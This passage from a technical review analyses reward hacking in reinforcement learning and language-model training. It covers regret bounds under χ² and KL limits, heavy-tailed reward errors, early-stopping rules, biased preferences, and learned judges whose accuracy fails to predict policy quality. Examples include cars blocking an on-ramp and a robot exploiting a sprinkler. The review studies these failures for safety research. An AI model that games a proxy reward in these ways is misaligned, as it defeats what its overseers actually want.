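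The bound covers only policies whose χ² divergence from the reference policy is within the limit. If the best policy does something the reference policy never does, its divergence is infinite, and the loss from not using it could be of any size. In a new environment, the bound covers only policies whose transitions resemble the old data, and there may be no such policies.

### Correlated proxies

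*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on the same idea. R2 is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with R1 is positive over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. By this definition, optimising R2 = −R1 isn't reward hacking, because −R1 is negatively correlated with R1 and so isn't a reasonable proxy for it.

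One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive as people usually do. But when the autonomous cars optimise average speed, they block a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramp never get on.

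Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true return of any policy π with finite χ². Let σ1 and σ2 be the standard deviations of R1 and R2 under the reference policy, and let all returns be averages per step, that is, the usual returns multiplied by 1 − γ. Then

[J1(π) − J1(ref)]/σ1 ≥ (1/r) · ( [J2(π) − J2(ref)]/σ2 − √((1 − r²)χ²) ).

The proof shifts and scales both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. It then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r², so by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument with q − p, its average under the new policy can rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that bound must come from an increase in the true reward.

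With r = 0.9 and χ² = 3, the last term is 0.75. A policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation is then guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least 0.27 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the proxy has to rise by more than 1.5 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement in the true reward, and no policy with χ² = 3 can raise the proxy by more than 1.73.

The theorem gives a reason to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty of σ2√(1 − r²) times √χ². If this penalised return is higher for the new policy than for the reference policy, the true return is higher too. However, for every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where no policy makes the lower bound positive, even though some policy improves on the reference under both rewards. In these environments, the method prevents reward hacking only by staying with the reference. The bound also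 compares the new policy with the reference rather than the best policy, so it limits regret only if the reference is nearly optimal.

### Similar actions can lead to different states

Differences in the actions that two policies choose in each state are easier to penalise than differences in which states they visit. But small differences in actions can lead to much larger differences in the states visited. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and has a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving to a bad state, where it stays. With γ = 0.99, it spends about 50 per cent of its discounted time in the good state. A policy that raises the chance to 2 per cent spends 34 per cent there. The χ² between the policies' shares of time in the two states is 0.11, about 33 times the average χ² between their actions.

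Laidlaw and colleagues use an environment of this kind to prove that no penalty on action differences alone can guarantee an improvement. For each penalty in a wide class, including KL divergence and χ² at any fixed strength, there is an environment where some policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised proxy but has a lower true return.

To penalise differences in the visited states and actions, they train a second network to tell the two policies' data apart and estimate χ² from its output. The theorem doesn't cover the errors in this estimate. They tested the method in 2024 on the traffic task and four others. In the pandemic task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political downsides. In the glucose task, it doses insulin, and the proxy gives more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. In a small gridworld, a robot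 waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the fifth task, they train a chatbot on a small reward model and use a larger one as the true reward.

The table gives the median true return over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
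| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | same as for actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not tried |

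Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalties on actions alone brought the policy back to about the reference's level, while the penalty on visited states and actions raised it above that level. The gain was large for glucose, but for the pandemic it closed only about a ninth of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward.

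These results are somewhat optimistic because each entry uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true return. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. Details of the penalty also mattered. In the traffic task, a χ² penalty on visited states alone reached only −2.18, worse than either penalty on actions.

For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so the policy does not influence which states it sees. Laidlaw and colleagues expect this to change as developers train language models over long conversations or with tools.

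### Heavy-tailed errors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's preferences between responses, commonly uses a KL penalty. The KL divergence, the sum of q log(q/p), is the average log-ratio of probabilities under the new policy. A response that the new policy makes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in this average, but as 1,000 in 1 + χ². The KL divergence therefore grows much less than χ² when rare responses become common.

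Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this leniency can make a KL limit useless. They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error and consider how the two rewards are distributed over the original model's responses. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the original model under the true reward.

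For responses with reward above t, the construction raises the total probability to c/t, which raises the average reward by at least about c. A hypothetical example with c = 10 illustrates how far this moves the policy from the data. The example assumes that the power-law error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and the exponential error exceeds t with probability e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | χ², power law |
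|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100,000,000 |

With power-law errors, a more extreme threshold lets the policy achieve the same gain with a smaller KL divergence. The policy has to produce the extreme responses less often, and their greater rarity doesn't fully offset this. With exponential errors, the KL divergence stays near 10 as the threshold rises. No other policy can do much better, because raising the average exponential error by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

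The last column shows that a limit on χ² would rule these policies out. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound implies that a limit on χ² caps the average error whenever the error has a finite variance under the original model, as it does for this power law. With a heavier tail, the variance is infinite and the χ² bound fails too.

For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence allows only a small gain from error. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true return without limit. For example, if the error and the true reward are normally distributed with the same variance, half of every gain in the learned reward is a gain in true reward. The theorem requires tails thinner than any exponential, although the published version covers all light tails. With an exponential tail, a weak enough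 penalty lets the penalised objective grow without limit, so no optimal policy exists.

Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed and the learned reward is wrong only on mediocre responses, those whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are light-tailed and average to zero at every level of true reward. Yet selecting for a very high learned reward favors mediocre responses with large errors, so the true reward never rises more than one standard deviation above average.

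To find out which case applies to language models, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 responses from a chatbot were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The highest-scoring sequence was about 1.9 above the chatbot's average, but the chatbot was so unlikely to produce it that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chatbot and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

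These rewards look light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. But Gao and colleagues (2023) found that optimising a reward model too far still lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works. Their tests and the chatbot experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues both date from 2024 and cover single responses, so they are weak evidence about later reward models or agents that act over many steps.

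The theorem also shows that harmful policies exist within the KL limit, but not that training finds them. A reward function with an upper limit removes the problem, but capping a reward can introduce a new error. For instance, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### When to stop optimising

Stopping training before the true return starts to fall is an alternative to limiting the distance from a reference. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that requires an upper limit θ, below 90 degrees, on the angle between R1 and R2 in the training environment.

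The rule follows from the path that training takes through the polytope of occupancy measures. If the path starts inside the polytope, it first runs straight in the direction that increases return under R2 fastest. Return under R1 also rises, because the directions of fastest increase for R1 and R2 are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it bends and continues along the face, which still increases return under R2 but may reduce it under R1. Each further face can bend the path more.

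Suppose a training step from πA to πB makes an angle φ with the direction of R2. The direction of R1 is at most θ away from that of R2, so it is at most φ + θ away from the step. The step can lower the true return only if this sum exceeds 90 degrees. It is therefore safe if φ is at most 90° − θ, or equivalently if

[J2(πB) − J2(πA)] / ‖η(πB) − η(πA)‖ ≥ sin θ · ‖R2‖,

where ‖R2‖ is the length of R2 after projection onto the directions of the polytope. The rule is to stop before the first step that fails this test. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when a step gains less than half of what a step of the same length could gain in the best direction.

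The guarantee depends on θ being a true upper limit. If the real angle is larger, the policy can end up as bad as if training had never stopped early. A second condition is that the gain per unit of distance keeps falling during training, so that once one step fails the test, all later steps fail too. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this condition holds for steepest ascent and expect it to hold approximately for most training methods. Without it, the rule may stop training too soon, but the true return still never falls before training stops.

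Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in gridworlds, randomly generated environments and tree-shaped environments, with 30,400 data points. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The rule prevented the fall in every case but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the return on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss is large because training stops as soon as the next step would lower the return under any reward within θ of R2, even if it would raise the return under nearly all the others. The true return can therefore end up lower than without the rule, and they recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

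A poor estimate of the angle makes this problem worse. In the Reacher experiment of Skalse and colleagues, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards corresponded to an angle of about 53 degrees. With that value for θ, training would have to stop at the first step more than 37 degrees away from the direction of R2, even though R2 was perfect. Computing the occupancy measure is also difficult in large environments, where it has to be approximated from recorded behaviour.

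### Regret while the reward is still being learned

The bounds above assume a fixed R2. Other work studies methods that alternate between training a policy and collecting preferences about its behaviour, and bounds their total regret over all rounds. If total regret after T rounds grows like √T, the average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

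Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn a correction to add to a hand-written proxy reward. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward and ask for preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy. The learning objective discourages corrections to trajectories that the proxy already ranks correctly. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the objective favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.

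They prove that total regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors, under several assumptions. The true return of a trajectory must be a weighted sum of known features, with known limits on the size of the weights and features. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one trajectory over another depends on the difference in their returns. When the standard comparison would reveal too little, the method must explore by comparing policies whose relative merits are still uncertain. If the transition function is unknown, the bound also grows with the number of states and actions.

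The version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested leaves out this exploration, so the regret bound doesn't apply to it. A separate theorem shows that once this version's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes noiseless preferences that reflect how far each trajectory falls short of optimal behaviour, but the experiments used simulated, noisy preferences based on returns. By the end, the method matched or beat every alternative in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, and its policies beat the reference policy in all four. But training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the glucose policy worse.

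People who give feedback may also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers M sources of preferences over n episodes, and assumes that each source's probability of preferring one trajectory differs from the correct probability by at most ω in total over all episodes. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the complexity of the environment, the paper's algorithm has a total regret of about √(n/M) + ω. The paper proves that no algorithm can do better than the larger of these two terms in the worst case.

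With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the first term is 50. More sources reduce this term but not ω. An algorithm that pools all the answers and treats them as unbiased can do far worse. In some environments its regret is about ω√n, which is 5,000 when ω = 50.

The limit on ω is the critical assumption. If a source's preference probabilities are off by one percentage point in every episode, ω is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after 100,000. The guaranteed bound on average regret then never falls below a level proportional to that one-point error, however long learning continues.

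The preferences may also depend on things the learner can't observe, such as what a user is trying to achieve. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) let the learner infer the hidden state from its observations with a learned model of the environment. Their bound on the error in the learned reward's parameters has three parts. The first shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The second comes from errors in the learned model, and more comparisons can't remove it. The third comes from a term that stabilises the estimate when the data contain too little variety.

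Zolnouri and Cayci assume that the influence of past states fades quickly, which stops errors in the inferred state from building up. For any action, the distributions over next states from any two states must overlap by a minimum amount, which depends on how similar the observations from different states are. If those observations overlap by half, the next-state distributions must overlap by more than 60 per cent. This excludes deterministic environments in which different states lead to different next states. The result is also not a regret bound, since Zolnouri and Cayci leave policy training to future work. A regret bound would require converting the parameter error into a reward error and then bounding its effect on the policies that training can reach.

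## What a safety claim based on reward distance must establish

Suppose a developer reports that a learned reward is close to the true one and concludes that a policy trained on it is safe. The conclusion follows only if all of these premises hold:

- The developer measured the distance from the true reward, or from a substitute known to be close to it.
- The estimate is accurate, even for transitions that are rare in the sample but common under the trained policy.
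- The regret bound is tight enough to be informative for the policies that training can reach and the environments where they will run.
- A policy with low regret is safe.
- The system fits the mathematical model behind the bound.

The argument often fails simply because the bound is too loose. With K = 400, EPIC's bound was informative only at distances below about 0.0003. Limiting policy change can tighten a bound, but only for policies within the limit. The argument's other premises need a different kind of evidence.

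### Substitutes for the true reward

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available for comparison outside benchmarks. One substitute they propose is the trusted proxy described earlier, which is within distance ε of the true reward. The creators of a benchmark could train such a proxy on a large set of human data.

A proxy is useful for ranking algorithms. If the proxy is within ε = 0.05 of the true reward, it correctly orders any two rewards whose measured distances differ by more than 0.1. An absolute guarantee is harder to get, because even an exact match with the proxy shows only that the distance from the true reward is at most 0.05, far above 0.0003. Establishing ε also requires comparing the proxy with the true reward. More human data reduces random errors in the proxy but doesn't remove mistakes that most people make in the same way.

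When no trusted proxy is available, Gleave and colleagues suggest training several rewards with different methods or data and looking for clusters of similar ones. They argue that larger clusters are more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at a similar result. Given their regret bound, researchers could also save effort by studying just one reward in a cluster with interpretability tools, which examine what a model has learned, and get some guarantee for the rest.

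The cluster argument fails when the methods share an error. Suppose canonical rewards are arrows again, and the true reward has length 1. Every learned reward is the true reward plus two errors. The first is the same for all of them, has length 1, and is at right angles to the true reward. The second is different for each, has length 0.1, and points in an unrelated direction. Any two learned rewards then have a correlation of 0.995, so the distance between them is only 0.05. But each has a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward, which is a distance of 0.38. Training a hundred more rewards in the same way would make the cluster larger but no closer to the true reward.

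Comparing separately trained rewards can expose an error. If two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward. A small distance between them doesn't rule out an error, because both could be far from the true reward.

Rewards are likely to share errors when they come from the same annotators, the same assumptions about behaviour, or language models trained on much the same text. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained caregiver agents with a judge from the Qwen family of language models, then compared its scores with those of a judge from the unrelated DeepSeek family. The correlation was at least 0.84 on every component of the reward, and the paper concludes that the agents were unlikely to be exploiting quirks of the Qwen family. That conclusion is reasonable, but a bias common to both families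 would also produce high agreement. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for learned simulators of robot environments, success rates after training with two different learned rewards had a correlation of 0.916, but the paper warns that this doesn't eliminate shared reward bias.

### What demonstrations can establish

Learning theory could replace a direct comparison of the learned and true rewards if it showed that some method always brings them close together. When the method learns from demonstrations, such a guarantee depends on the behavioural model, the algorithm's assumption about how a person's reward determines their actions.

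*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* defines robustness to a wrong model. When an algorithm assumes model f but the demonstrator follows model g, f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if every reward that fits the observed behaviour under f lies within ε of the true reward. The definition also requires that the error stay within ε when f is correct, and that f can explain every policy that g produces.

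Some wrong assumptions are harmless. In the Boltzmann-rational model of a demonstrator, the parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. If the real β is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, it learns a reward twice as large as the true one, which ranks policies in the same order.

A wrong discount factor does more damage. Suppose a demonstrator who always takes the better option has γ = 0.9 and chooses a reward of 6 now over a reward of 10 five steps later, because the later reward is worth only 5.9 after discounting. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.95 would infer that the later reward is at most 7.8. This error is moderate, but others can be much larger. The paper proves that for the standard behavioural models, any error in the discount factor, however small, removes the guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5, as does an error in the environment model. Assuming optimal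 behaviour can't guarantee a very small distance even when the assumption is correct, because rewards with the same optimal policies may order the other policies differently.

These worst-case results partly reflect how many reward functions the theory allows. Restricting the set of possible rewards might exclude the problematic pairs, but the set must still contain the true reward. The paper also suggests that a probabilistic definition or a weaker distance could lead to milder conclusions.

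People depart from the standard behavioural models in known ways. Skalse cites evidence that they are sensitive to risk and that their discounting is better described as hyperbolic than exponential. He also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the learned reward, and more accurate models reduced them. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an algorithm that learns the reward and the behavioural model together from the same data, and favours simple explanations, can't exclude certain degenerate ones, such as that the person wanted to do exactly what they did.

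### What preferences can establish

When one outcome is far worse than another, as a collision is than a late parcel, preferences can show which is worse but reveal little about how much worse. This weakness matters most for rare disasters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer the better of two trajectories with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in return. They choose the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons if d is 10, and about once in 485 million if d is 20. A data set of 10,000 comparisons can hardly distinguish these two cases. Comparing a collision with something almost as bad would reveal more, if people could make that judgement consistently.

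The Bradley–Terry model may also be wrong. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to compare whole trajectories instead of short segments, to reduce the effect of misspecified preference models. Their theorem still assumes the model is right, and its bound on total regret doesn't guarantee that the final reward is close to the true one.

### Finding rare errors

If each independent sample hits a bad transition with probability p, the chance that n samples all miss it is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1/100,000, a batch of 32,768 transitions, the size Gleave and colleagues used in their more careful runs, has a 72 per cent chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 300,000 samples, or roughly 3/p. The 30 repetitions of their estimate contain 983,040 transitions in total, which is enough for this p. But if p is one in a million, all 30 together have a 37 per cent chance of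 missing it.

By the same formula, if 32,768 independent samples contain no error, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of sampling a bad transition is below about 1 in 11,000. A trained policy may make such a transition far more often.

Recorded episodes contain less information than the same number of independent transitions, because neighbouring transitions are similar. With 100 steps per episode, 32,768 transitions come from about 328 episodes. If one episode in 500 enters a region where the reward is wrong and spends half its steps there, the region accounts for one transition in 1,000. A sample of 32,768 independent transitions would include about 33 from the region and almost never miss it. But there is a 52 per cent chance that none of the 328 episodes enters it. A confidence interval that treats the transitions as independent would therefore be far too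 narrow.

More data doesn't help if the sampling policy never reaches the states where the reward is wrong, as can happen with Mirage. It also doesn't correct a biased estimator, such as the one that assigned a large distance to equivalent rewards in Reacher.

### Low regret and rare catastrophes

Even a correct and tight bound on regret may allow a policy that most people would call unsafe. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a total reward of up to 10,000 for deliveries over its working life and a penalty of 100,000 if it kills someone. Ignoring discounting, its return can range from −100,000, if it kills someone and delivers nothing, to 10,000, if it delivers everything safely, which is a range of 110,000.

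A policy that delivers everything but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone loses 100 on average, or 1 per cent of the income from deliveries. Its relative regret is only 0.09 per cent, because regret is divided by the range of returns, which the catastrophe widens. A guarantee that relative regret is at most 1 per cent would allow a 1.1 per cent probability of death, or 110 expected deaths among 10,000 robots. Increasing the penalty barely helps, because it also widens the range. However large the penalty is, a 1 per cent limit on relative regret still permits a probability of death above 1 per cent.

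A dangerous policy can even have zero regret. If a risky route allows extra deliveries worth more than 100, taking it is optimal under R1. When the penalty for a death is finite, the reward for enough extra deliveries will always exceed the expected penalty from a small enough probability of death.

A separate constraint would limit the probability of a death directly. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises return only among policies whose expected cost stays below a limit. Cost is a second function of the transition. If a death costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected total cost is at least the probability of a death, and reward from deliveries can't offset it. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would mean at most 0.1 expected deaths among the 10,000 robots. The cost should not be discounted, because with γ = 0.99 a death at step 500 would count for less than 1 per cent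 of an immediate one.

The constraint needs its own evidence. If the robot takes a million steps and a learned cost function is wrong by up to ε on each, the expected total can be wrong by up to a million times ε. Keeping that error within 1 in 100,000 requires ε to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Testing the policy directly would require about 300,000 simulated working lives without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a death in one working life is at most 1 in 100,000.

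### When a large distance is harmless

A large distance doesn't prove that a reward is dangerous. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions in a single state. R1 gives the actions 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. R2 also gives 10 to the first action but reverses the values of the other nine. With uniform coverage, the correlation between the two rewards is −0.45 and their EPIC distance is 0.85. Both have the same optimal policy, so an agent that fully optimises R2 loses nothing under R1. An agent that stops optimising early might lose a lot, because the second-best action under R2 is the worst under R1.

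A large STARC distance is stronger evidence of a problem, because STARC distances are complete, which implies that a harmful change of policy is possible when the distance is large. But training may never make that change, so rejecting every reward with a large distance would also reject some that lead to good policies.

### Where language-model agents depart from the theory

The theorems assume that reward depends only on the current transition and that the set of actions is fixed. Most also assume finitely many states. A language model can be described in these terms if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Because the state contains the whole conversation, the reward can depend on anything in it. The number of states is finite if texts have a maximum length, but with 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, so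 a K based on uniform coverage makes the bound meaningless.

The description fits less well when the model acts as an agent. The text may not show what the user wants or what is happening on a remote computer, so the true reward can depend on facts outside the state. Giving the agent a new tool adds actions that earlier reward comparisons didn't cover. Some developers also use judges that compare two responses instead of scoring each one. If a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no reward function can reproduce its choices, so there is no reward distance to measure.

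### Do reward-model scores predict the trained policy?

Developers of language models usually evaluate reward models by accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines this as how often the reward model and the true reward rank two responses to a prompt in the same order. Accuracy ignores the size of errors, so a few huge ones barely lower it. According to the paper, accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of responses can also mislead when the policy's own responses are different.

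*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy was related to the policy's regret, but regret varied considerably among policies whose reward models were about equally accurate. The relation was stronger when the reward model was used only to pick the best of several responses than when it was used to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

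In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast with many more reward models. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. They also had each of 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests. The benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87.

In training, however, a higher benchmark score did not reliably lead to a better result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, starting from an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a model trained directly on the preference data. But results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from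 different prompts, even if it had a top benchmark score. They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for good training results.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, also found that a higher benchmark score didn't always produce a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by encouraging longer answers, while the 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer lengths much more stable.

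Benchmark accuracy can fail to show that a judge will ruin a policy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with two judges, language models that give reasons before choosing the better response. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved while the other's performance on separate tests collapsed. RRM-32B, the judge used in the failed run, more often made the right choice for the wrong reasons. On one benchmark, it did so in 59 per cent of its correct choices, compared with 40 per cent for the other judge.

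Lai and colleagues therefore propose a fidelity score, which counts a choice as correct only if the judge's reasons also match a reference. Across seven judges, fidelity predicted the quality of the trained policies far better than accuracy did, but much of the difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The table compares the published correlations with those recalculated from the paper's figures for the other six judges.

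| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, seven judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Accuracy was a fair guide among the judges that worked, but it did not identify the one that failed, and a safety claim depends on detecting such failures. Fidelity did better, but seven judges are too few to show that it would do so in other settings. In addition, the same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, produced the reference reasons and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them.

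Training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of five sizes to compare short stories and measured their accuracy by agreement with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with this reference judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet the judges that answered immediately produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the same reference judge.

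When trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached a peak rating of 961 on a chess-style Elo scale if the judge did not reason and 803 if it did. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had fallen to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size but without the special training was rated 542, although that judge agreed with the reference in only 60 per cent of test cases, compared with 83 per cent for the specially trained judge.

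Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause. The reference matched the Reddit votes in 79 per cent of test cases, but those cases were stories written by people. Its error on stories written by the trained policies is unknown, a weakness it shares with any trusted proxy. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

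An accurate judge can also fail by giving every response nearly the same score. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test set, but in eight groups of responses saved during training, its rewards hardly varied within a group. The training method learns from differences within each group, so it could learn little from these rewards. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards and trained the best policy. The paper recommends choosing a judge by the quality of the policy it trains, not by its accuracy on a fixed test set alone.
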